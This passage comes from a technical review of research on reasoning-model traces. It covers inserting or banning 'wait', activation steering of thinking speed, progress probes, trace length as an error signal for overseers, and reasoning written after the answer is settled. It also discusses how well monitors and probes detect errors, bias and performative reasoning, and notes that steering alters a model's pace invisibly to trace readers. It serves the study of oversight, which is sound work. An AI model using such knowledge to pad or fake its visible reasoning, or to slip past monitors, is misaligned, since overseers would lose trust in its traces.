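| GPQA | 18 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 180 | 50.6% → 52.2% |
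| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% → 68.2% | 1,275 | 91.5% → 93.7% |
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% → 79.8% | 401 | 86.3% → 89.5% |

On the 178 affected traces, the model lost 20 right answers, 12 of them on MATH-500. It gained about 46 on the others. Part of that gain may come from answers that had never finished, since 41 answers containing "wait" had run to the output limit without a second end-of-thinking token.

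The losses suggest that the continued reasoning was making up for exits that came too soon. QwQ-32B's results on MATH-500 also suggest this. The model regenerated the token 77% of the time when its trial answer at the exit point was wrong, compared with about 35% when it was right. A good stopping rule therefore matters more when the model is forced to stop cleanly. With Dynasor, which cuts more of the trace than DEER, the same bias lowered the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 74% to 70%.

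Attention is evidently only part of the cause. Setting $\alpha = -4$, which draws attention away from the token, made answers longer, as expected, but slightly lowered the regeneration rate, to 13.3%. QwQ-32B responded weakly to the bias, and its rate with DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. It regenerated the token 60% of the time when the researchers gave it an empty thinking phase, while the other models almost never did. Koh and colleagues attribute this to a habit from training.

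Changing the text worked just as well. Adding a phrase that announces the answer before the end-of-thinking token lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's rate to 0.1%, with 74.6% accuracy. Inserting the token twice lowered the rate to 4.4%. Preventing the model from writing a second end-of-thinking token lowered the rate to zero by definition, but the average answer grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%. The added phrase's success suggests that models learn to stop at the end-of-thinking token when the text before it sounds finished. An operator who can't alter attention could use such a phrase instead.

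### Banning "wait"

If inserting "wait" can raise accuracy, we might expect banning it to lower accuracy. Often it doesn't. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, describe a controller called NoWait that bans words associated with reflection:

1. The researchers collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. Their list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "maybe" and "now".
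2. For each model, software finds every token in the vocabulary that contains one of these words, such as "Wait" or "WAIT". The researchers removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".
3. While the model writes, the software gives all the remaining tokens on the list a very low score, so the sampler almost never picks them.

Three text models from 2025 gave these results, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

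| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | NoWait |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% (7,542) | 95.5% (5,267) |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% (14,142) | 71.3% (11,907) |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% (15,240) | 68.0% (10,548) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC 2023 | 90.0% (6,366) | 96.0% (4,524) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2024 | 70.0% (15,161) | 69.3% (11,185) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% (16,257) | 62.7% (12,490) |
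| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% (6,424) | 96.7% (5,560) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% (12,720) | 83.3% (10,732) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% (14,987) | 64.4% (12,930) |

With NoWait, the traces were 13–31% shorter, while accuracy rose in five cases and fell in four. Most of the changes in accuracy are too small to be meaningful on benchmarks of 30 or 40 problems. The paper reports five runs per benchmark, but some of its scores are impossible with that number. For example, an average of 91.25% on 40 problems requires an even number of runs. The researchers also counted a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing, so NoWait may have gained some accuracy by helping the model finish in time.

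Models that reason about images lost more accuracy. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's output shrank by 40–60% on four benchmarks, but its accuracy fell on all of them, by as much as 7 points. The claim that NoWait shortens traces without making models less useful is therefore too strong. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an outside test on another such model. Banning the words shortened its average output from 1,272 tokens to 1,040 and lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 74.1%. Skipping the thinking phase lowered accuracy to 68.9%.

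A model can still check its work when words like "wait" are banned. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. Counting "wait" is therefore an unreliable way to measure how much checking a trace contains.

With NoWait, the smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute these losses to training, because the small models learned to reason by imitating the output of other models, while Qwen3-32B learned by reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-32B is also the largest of the four, so size could also explain the difference.

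### Two roles for the same word

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, tracked the model's answer around each "wait". They forced the model to answer at successive points in a trace and calculated the probability it gave to the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually rose suddenly. They call the steepest rise the "probability jump" and locate it by comparing the average of the four measurements before each point with the average of the four after it.

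They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". In the jacket example used earlier to compare DEER and Dynasor, the jump comes when the model's answer changes from $45 to $42. The "wait" at token 150 is a rethink because the model hasn't found the right answer yet. The one at token 310 is a recall because the model has already reached $42 and can only confirm that answer or abandon it.

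The labels depend only on position, so a pointless recheck counts as a rethink if it comes early enough. Assigning them also requires the correct answer and the rest of the trace, so a controller can't use them to decide whether to ban or insert a particular "wait" while the model is still writing.

How useful a rethink is depends on the model's training. Hwang and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, a successor to s1-32B trained on about 1,000. In traces that ended correctly, s1.1-32B used about 1.5 times as many rethinks. But the DeepSeek model's rethinks were about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. s1.1-32B seems to have learned from its small training set to write the word that marks a rethink, but learned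 less well when a rethink is useful.

Skywork AI saw a related difference while training its own model. Versions that scored well on unfamiliar questions produced less predictable text at words such as "wait" than versions that had only picked up the style of reasoning.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that budget forcing works because a probability jump occurs once the number of "wait"s reaches some internal threshold. They didn't test this, and there is a simpler explanation. If each rethink has an independent 5% chance of leading to the right answer, the model has a 40% chance of reaching it within 10 rethinks and a 64% chance within 20. Adding "wait"s would then help by giving the model more attempts, without any threshold.

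In an exploratory test, Hwang and colleagues banned words associated with right answers, words associated with wrong answers, or both. Banning only the words associated with wrong answers lowered average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 from 81.0% to 77.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but raised it from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1-32B. The QwQ result seems to contradict NoWait, but the two methods banned different words. The words most strongly associated with QwQ-32B's errors include "The", "This", "If" and "In", and a model that can't use these may have trouble writing ordinary sentences. The test therefore provides little evidence about "wait". Hwang and colleagues also describe their analysis as correlational.

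### Why inserting and banning can both help

The two roles explain why inserting "wait" and banning it can both be useful. Inserting it helps if the model would otherwise stop before finding the right answer, as s1-32B did with "raspberry", but it can also lead the model away from a correct answer. Banning it helps if the model has already found the answer and would use another thousand tokens to confirm it. If the model hasn't found the answer yet, the ban can prevent the rethinking that would have led to it.

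The effect on accuracy then depends on how often a model is still wrong when it would naturally stop, and how well it can correct itself without the word. This fits the results for the small Qwen3 models, which lost the most accuracy on the hardest problems. It also fits the modest gains from the first forced continuations and the losses from later ones, because after enough continuations most of the remaining "wait"s are recalls or failed rethinks. A direct test of the explanation would be to insert or ban a single "wait" at a known position relative to the jump, but none of these experiments did that.

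### Changing the pace through the activations

An external controller can also act on the model's activations and let the model choose the words. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's shortest traces on MATH-500 typically began with "To" or "First" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the model to begin with "To" made its output 5.4 times shorter on average across four benchmarks, but it kept only 60% of its original accuracy.

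This gave the researchers a way to produce a short and a long trace for the same question. They used these pairs to find a direction in the activations that separates fast reasoning from slow:

1. Sample fast and slow traces for 7,500 training problems, and keep the pairs in which both answers are correct.
2. Keep the first two steps of the fast trace, and cut the slow trace to about the same length.
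3. Run both through the model, and record the activations at the last token in each layer.
4. Subtract the slow activations from the fast ones in half of the pairs, and the fast from the slow in the other half.
5. Use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to extract a direction $v$ for each layer.

Reversing half of the differences matters because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. If all the differences pointed from slow to fast, this would remove most of what they have in common. Reversing half of them brings the average close to zero, so the analysis can still find the shared direction.

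While the model writes, the software changes the activations $h$ in selected layers at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the reasoning brisker, and a negative one makes the model check and backtrack more. Lin and colleagues also tried varying $\alpha$ adaptively between −4 and 4. Their software compares the next-token predictions read from the model's early layers with those of its last layer. A large disagreement suggests a difficult step, so the software slows the model down there and then gradually speeds it up again.

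These are the results on AIME 2024, averaged over eight attempts per problem, with the number of tokens in brackets:

| Model | Unmodified | One added "Wait" | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = -4$ | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B DeepSeek | 52.5% (12,451) | 52.1% (12,704) | 50.4% (10,943) | 55.4% (15,145) | 53.8% (10,851) |
| 32B DeepSeek | 69.2% (10,680) | 68.3% (11,323) | 60.8% (8,000) | 73.8% (14,255) | 70.7% (9,323) |
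| QwQ-32B | 76.7% (13,627) | 76.2% (13,869) | 76.2% (12,192) | 78.7% (15,192) | 77.8% (12,365) |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% (14,754) | 74.2% (14,875) | 73.8% (14,131) | 75.4% (15,910) | 77.5% (13,629) |

Lin and colleagues ran the same comparison on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, slowing the model down with $\alpha = -4$ raised accuracy in 14, while adding one "Wait" lowered it in 13. The comparison isn't quite fair, because steering usually added more tokens than the single "Wait" did. The adaptive version avoids this problem because it used fewer tokens than the unmodified model in every combination, 8.6% fewer on average. Its accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points and never fell, though the individual gains were small.

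Speeding the model up also did better than cutting its trace at a matching length, by 8 to 11 points on average. Those cuts are a weak baseline, because they came at fixed lengths rather than where a rule such as DEER would have stopped the reasoning.

A given $\alpha$ doesn't correspond to a particular length. Setting $\alpha$ to −4 lengthened the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output by 25–42%, depending on the benchmark, but Qwen3-8B's by only 5–9%. An operator would have to calibrate $\alpha$ for each model and would still need a token limit to guarantee a maximum length.

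### Reading progress from the activations

These experiments suggest that the model's activations carry information about how it is reasoning and whether the work is finished, and that one inserted token may not be enough to change this. Without steering, the activations depend only on the model's weights and the text so far. An inserted end-of-thinking token is one of what may be thousands of tokens in that text, and if the rest look like an unfinished calculation, the model may continue it. Steering changes the activations without adding any text, so someone who reads only the trace can't tell that software altered the pace.

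If the model's state encodes how much work is left, a probe might be able to read it. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) generated traces for about 25,000 mathematics questions with each of three small models. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained a linear probe to predict which part a token came from, based on the activations at that token. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

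The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time and off by 1.1 parts on average. On traces longer than the 16,000-token maximum in its training data, its accuracy fell to 21.2% and its average error rose to 2.0 parts. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, another small reasoning model, accuracy at the same depth fell from 30.7% to 13.1%, and the average error rose to almost 3 parts, which is worse than the 2.5 that would come from always guessing the fifth part.

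We would expect this pattern if the probes partly read the token's position. A probe that detects that a token is number 3,000, and has learned how long traces usually are, can estimate progress without any information about the problem. The estimate fails when the trace is much longer than those in training. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their position-based labels can't rule out this explanation. The probes are therefore weak evidence that a model represents how close it is to a solution.

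Progress is also hard to define while a model is still writing, because the same unfinished trace can have a short continuation on one run and a long one on another. The same token may then be halfway through one trace and a third of the way through the other. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to write progress estimates into their traces. On mathematics problems, the best version was off by 16 percentage points on average, which beat estimates based on position and typical length. It improved on the probes in that respect, but its error still tended to grow with the length of the trace.

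## What the length of an uncontrolled trace predicts

When no controller is running, the length of a trace may carry information about the answer. Length is an attractive signal because measuring it takes almost no extra work. An overseer has to change the prompt to get a model's stated confidence, run the model several times to compare its answers, or have access to the activations to use a probe. Commercial reasoning services don't reveal the probabilities of their reasoning tokens, according to *SELFDOUBT*, a paper on detecting doubt from the wording of a trace. Counting tokens requires none of this, or even reading the trace. The count may be available even if the provider hides the text, since a company that bills reasoning as output, as OpenAI does, has to count the tokens.

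Researchers have tested the length of a trace as a sign of error, difficulty and bias. Length does little to reveal reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its answers earn rewards, and a token count can't show whether a trace is faithful.

### Wrong answers

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. The models had 7 or 32 billion parameters and were all built on Qwen2.5. The paper used AUROC to measure how well trace length separated each model's wrong answers from its right ones. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.62 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) to 0.81 on TriviaQA (trivia questions).

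Trace length did about as well as asking the model how confident it was, and the average scores of the two methods were within 0.03 of each other for every model. The two signals overlap only partly, so combining them helps. When the researchers put both on the same scale and added them, the sum was the best method in 110 of 120 tests on the 32-billion-parameter models.

The Qwen2.5 models showed little of this pattern before reasoning training. Devic and colleagues conclude that such training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness. They also checked whether the pattern could come from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the whole response, so each token in a longer response receives a smaller penalty. This could train a model to give longer responses when it is wrong.

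To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with a corrected version that removes the quirk. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the correction, so the quirk isn't necessary for the effect. But a gain of about 0.03 is small for a change they describe as fundamental.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes the role of reasoning training. He compared eight configurations of open models: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking on and off, two Olmo 3 reasoning models, and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. Each configuration answered 1,171 problems eight times.

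On MATH-500, the AUROC of output length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, with Gemma-3-27B scoring highest. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the reasoning models would show the stronger link, but the average was 0.872 for the four reasoning configurations and 0.878 for the other four. A model outside thinking mode can still write out its working in the answer, which may be why length is informative for those models too.

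Althoubi argues that answer format explains the disagreement. In his data, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where solutions vary greatly in length, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues used mostly knowledge questions, many of them multiple-choice.

This is plausible, but Althoubi's benchmarks can't separate the effect of format from that of subject, because all the open-ended problems are competition mathematics. OpenThinker2's results don't settle the question either, since it scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, which is open-ended but not mathematical, and 0.80 on MedQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions.

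The evidence about training is also limited, because only the two Gemma models among the eight configurations have had no reasoning training. Qwen3 with thinking switched off has had it, since it uses the same weights as Qwen3 with thinking switched on. The Gemma results show that length can be a strong signal in mathematics without reasoning training, but they leave open whether the training makes a difference on knowledge questions, where Devic and colleagues saw the change.

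### Guessing and the move to other benchmarks

Multiple-choice questions limit any signal of this kind, because a lucky guess looks just like a wrong one until someone grades it. Althoubi calculates the limit. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

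A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but could only toss a coin between a lucky guess and a wrong answer. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-K)c}{a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. By this formula, it could answer 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could score above 0.735.

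But guessing can't explain all of the weakness. For Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on, the limit on GPQA Diamond is 0.927, well above 0.798, the highest value length reached on any multiple-choice benchmark.

An overseer who tests length on one benchmark can't assume that it will work as well on another. In all eight configurations, the AUROC of length was lower on Althoubi's other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. This drop was larger than that of any other signal in six configurations and almost tied for the largest in the other two, but the probability that the model gave to its own text became more informative in six of the eight.

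Two of those four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which probably accounts for much of the loss. The study's highest AUROC, 0.965, came from AMC, which is also outside MATH-500 but is open-ended mathematics. Length seems to transfer reasonably well between similar kinds of problem but badly between different ones.

The signal also weakens in the cases where an overseer would most want a warning. Devic and colleagues found that both length and stated confidence tended to do worse on sets of hard questions that the models often got wrong.

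### How much right and wrong traces overlap

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models: Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (27 billion), both from 2026, and Magistral Small, from 2025. Each model answered 1,000 questions three times from each of four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science and general knowledge.

On every benchmark, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The lengths of the two groups still overlapped widely, so long traces were often right and short ones often wrong. The ratios also come from pooled data for three models whose traces usually differ in length, which produced two separate peaks in the lengths on TriviaQA.

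Length had an average AUROC of 0.686, which is respectable compared with more demanding methods. Sampling ten answers and checking how much their meanings differ scored 0.678. The researchers' own method, which combines a reading of the activations with the uncertainty of each token, scored 0.711. They left out responses that hit the output limit or gave no readable answer, so length may do somewhat better in practice if an overseer counts unfinished responses as failures.

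To find out which methods were measuring length indirectly, the researchers sorted the outputs into ten groups of similar length and compared right and wrong answers within each group. The score for length itself necessarily fell, to 0.524. The score for a method that makes five passes through the model fell from 0.696 to about 0.60, which means that much of its apparent skill came from length. The score for the researchers' own method fell by only 0.018.

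Braun and colleagues then lengthened traces artificially, using Gemma 4 and 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow:

1. The model answers with an empty thinking phase.
2. The researchers fill the thinking phase with counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") and place the same answer after it.
3. They check that this answer is still the model's most likely one.
4. They repeat this at 100 different lengths, up to 20,000 tokens.

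The answer stayed the same, so any change in an uncertainty score came from the padding. Scores that add up a quantity over all tokens rose as the counting went on. Scores that take an average moved toward the value for the counting text, which is very predictable. If token count were the score, the longest version would appear by far the most uncertain, although the model still answered "white".

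The test shows that length can change enormously without any change in the answer, so habitual padding could trigger a false alarm. But Gemma 4 didn't write the counting itself, and the questions were trivial, so we can't tell from this test how often the extra text in ordinary traces is equally irrelevant.

On some tasks, longer traces go with better answers, the reverse of the usual relationship. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asks models to identify causes and effects in written passages. Most models did slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest quarter. The correlation between length and score was below 0.2, and it was statistically significant for only two models. An overseer who flagged long traces on this task would have picked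 out slightly better answers than average.

### Length or words of doubt?

Devic and colleagues trace the signal to "forking tokens", points where a model is very uncertain about the next token. Many of these are words such as "maybe" and "wait". Traces with more forking tokens tend to be longer, with a median correlation above 0.8 across the benchmarks. Counting occurrences of the 50 most uncertain tokens gave OpenThinker2 an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly higher than length did. Counting a single word did almost as well, at 0.724, and the best word was "maybe" on seven of the ten benchmarks. The researchers chose the best word for each benchmark after seeing the results, which inflates the 0.724.

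Althoubi argues instead that counting words of doubt is an indirect way of measuring length, because a longer trace has more room for every kind of word. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

Other experiments suggest that, on at least some tasks, a trace's wording helps predict whether its answer is right, beyond what its length predicts. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME problems into five groups by length. Accuracy fell from each group to the next longer one. Within each group, wrong traces recalculated the same numbers more often than right ones and tended to contradict themselves more. Harder problems may cause more recalculation at any given length, so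 part of this difference could reflect the problems rather than the individual attempts.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing attempts at the same puzzle. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples, wrong traces had 0.43 more words of doubt per 1,000 characters than right traces of similar length. On a reasoning task called Cortes, wrong traces contained more repetition. Software can count such features with little compute, but it needs the text, so this doesn't help an overseer who can see only the number of tokens.

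### Difficult questions

If models spent more tokens on harder problems, an overseer could at least use length to identify the difficult ones. This is hard to test because difficulty can rarely be measured exactly, but Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, found a case where it can.

They used A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a maze. For each cell, A* adds the number of steps taken from the start, $g$, to an estimate of the steps left, $h$:

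$$f = g + h.$$

The estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. If a cell is four steps from the start, and the goal is three columns and two rows away, then $f = 4 + 5 = 9$. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore and always takes the one with the lowest $f$.

Palod and colleagues recorded every A* operation as text, with one entry when the algorithm adds a cell to the list and another when it explores that cell. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations, which also determines the length of the correct trace. They then trained a small model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and their A* traces. All the mazes were 30 by 30 grids generated with the same method, Wilson's algorithm.

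The model solved 80% of new mazes of this kind, and the length of its traces roughly followed that of the A* traces. It solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, sometimes writing 32,000 tokens, the maximum, without finding a route. On mazes generated by other methods, trace length was only loosely related to difficulty, and for one method there was no relationship. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs.

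The experiment gives good evidence that length can track difficulty on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones. It doesn't directly show that traces get longer as problems become less familiar, because the researchers didn't measure familiarity on a scale. An empty grid is also less trivial for A* than for a person. Every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal lies on some shortest route, so A* may explore many of them.

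It's also unclear how far the result applies to large reasoning models. The maze model learned to imitate one algorithm on one kind of maze, and it produced its traces on empty grids while mostly failing to solve them. A large model has seen far more varied problems and may have learned by reinforcement to write whatever text helps it answer. Still, the maze experiment suggests that length is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, and an operator can't easily tell which questions are unfamiliar to a large model.

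Human response times are another measure of difficulty. Wang reanalysed data from a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues, who reported that reasoning models write longer traces on problems that take people longer. On H-ARC, the rank correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models from 2025, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking phase. The correlation for reasoning models is positive but weak, since even at 0.30 the human ranking accounts for only 9% of the variation in the model's ranking.

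People and models also differed on individual attempts. On the same H-ARC puzzle, people who succeeded took about 27% longer than people who failed, partly because some who failed gave up after a few moves. The models' failed traces, in contrast, were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

This result is limited because each model answered each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. The models also failed most of the puzzles, and QwQ-32B solved only 20 of 400. When Wang analysed the models separately from the people, successful traces were longer than failed ones on Cortes, although each model made only five to eight errors there.

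*ShorterBetter* (2025) reports an experiment in which the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models answered each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, the wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because the right and wrong answers were to the same problems, but a few traces stuck in loops could account for a good part of the average.

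Harder questions tend to produce longer traces. Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on about 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. The traces that led to correct answers grew steadily longer with difficulty. Within each difficulty level, trace length still distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than chance.

A long trace can therefore mean that the question is hard, that this attempt has gone badly, or both. Wang's estimates for H-ARC suggest that the question's difficulty matters more. Traces on puzzles that every model failed were about 3.4 times as long as traces on puzzles that every model solved, while failed and successful attempts at the same puzzle differed in length by 26%. An overseer who flags the longest traces in a mixed set will probably flag mostly hard questions, including many that the model answered correctly. Comparing several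 attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but it requires repeated sampling, which removes the main advantage of using length.

### Biased answers and false alarms

*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of social bias in reasoning traces using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A question might describe an older and a younger person and ask which of them is bad with technology, with no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched the stereotype.

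One study used a language model to label each trace for six kinds of behaviour, rather than relying on length. These included assumptions about a group, use of outside knowledge, and "overthinking", which meant excessive doubt or going back over the same options more than three times. Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, especially when the question gave too little information. The analysis accounted for the prompt, the type of question, the social category and the model.

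The results are better evidence about indecision than about length. A trace that keeps returning to the same options will usually be long, so overthinking and length must overlap. But the overthinking label depends on what the model wrote, and a long trace that works carefully through the evidence wouldn't get it. Asking for more reasoning also didn't make bias more common among errors. On questions that gave too little information to answer, a smaller share of gpt-oss-120b's wrong answers matched the stereotype at medium effort than at low effort.

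Only 0.72% of the Qwen3 answers were biased, which makes them hard to pick out even with a very good signal. An invented example shows why. Suppose an overseer flags every trace above a certain length, and the flag catches 80% of bad answers but also 20% of good ones. If the lengths of both groups follow bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, better than length achieved in most of the tests above. Out of 10,000 answers, the overseer would get these results:

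| Share of answers that are bad | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common bad answers are. As bad answers become rarer, false alarms eventually outnumber correct ones.

Ramineni and colleagues found the same effect. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.98, partly because it also used the type of question, and biased answers were concentrated among questions with too little information. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that were biased, averaged only about 0.44 across all thresholds. That is about 60 times the precision of flagging answers at random, but it still means many false alarms.

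How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged answer. At the rates in the bottom row of the table, reviewing only flagged answers would uncover bad ones about four times as fast as reviewing answers at random, but blocking every flagged answer would block about 25 good answers for each bad one.

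## How much of the trace comes after the answer is settled

A model can keep writing after it has settled on an answer, so some of a trace's length may have nothing to do with reaching that answer. In the jacket example used earlier to compare DEER and Dynasor, the model had reached the right saving, $42, by token 310, but its trace was 640 tokens long. The commitment point is the place in a trace after which the model's answer stays the same. Researchers call the text after that point performative reasoning if it still reads as if the model were working out the answer.

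Four studies from 2026 looked for reasoning that comes after the answer is settled. All found a lot of it, but the amount depends on the task, the model and how it is measured.

### Finding the commitment point

One way to find where the answer is settled is to cut a finished trace after each sentence or paragraph, force the model to answer at each cut, and look for the last cut at which the answer changes. This assumes that a forced answer shows what the model had already worked out. But Mo and colleagues found that the phrase used to force an answer can influence it. The model may also do some of the remaining reasoning while it answers.

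In the other method, researchers read the model's activations without changing the trace. They train a probe on partial traces to predict the model's eventual answer, then check how early the predictions become accurate. This assumes that the model has settled on any answer the probe can predict. But an answer may be predictable before the model has settled on it, just as someone who knows a friend's habits may be able to predict what the friend will order before the friend has decided.

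Both methods use the model's own final answer as the reference, so a model can commit early to a wrong answer.

### Recall questions and harder ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two large open models from 2025. It compared results on GPQA Diamond with those on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of mostly recall-based multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. A monitor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each partial trace and named the answer the text pointed to, or gave none if the text didn't favour one yet.

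Accuracy depended on the type of probe. A linear probe that used only the latest token correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU 32% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token, was correct 88% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels scored only 28%, about chance.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues calculated how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, and took the difference. A value near zero means that the two improved at the same pace:

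| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for gpt-oss-120b. The measure doesn't count a constant lead, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The monitor was also instructed to withhold an answer rather than guess, which probably widened the gap on MMLU.

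Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces contrast reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged with reasoning that corrects it. In the first, the question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident in one option before the reasoning began, and its reading didn't change, although the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the second, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning accounted for the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's reading changed. An early exit at 85% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

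Expressions of doubt in a trace give some indication of whether the probe's confidence was high throughout. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, it stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Those traces had 0.020 reversals, reconsiderations or sudden insights per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Such moments were therefore about half as common in the confident traces, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The researchers also found that these moments did not consistently come before or after the shifts.

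Boppana and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to end the reasoning, and took its prediction as the answer. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA Diamond. In both cases, accuracy stayed at 97% of its original level. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Because the probe chooses among four options, this method can't answer open-ended questions.

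In smaller DeepSeek models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), the answers to MMLU questions became readable later in the trace than they did in the full model. Tests on small models may therefore understate how much a large model writes after it has settled on an answer it can recall.

### One decisive sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence that settles the answer. They tested a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, from 2026, along with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B, both from 2025. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. After every sentence, the researchers forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

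$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

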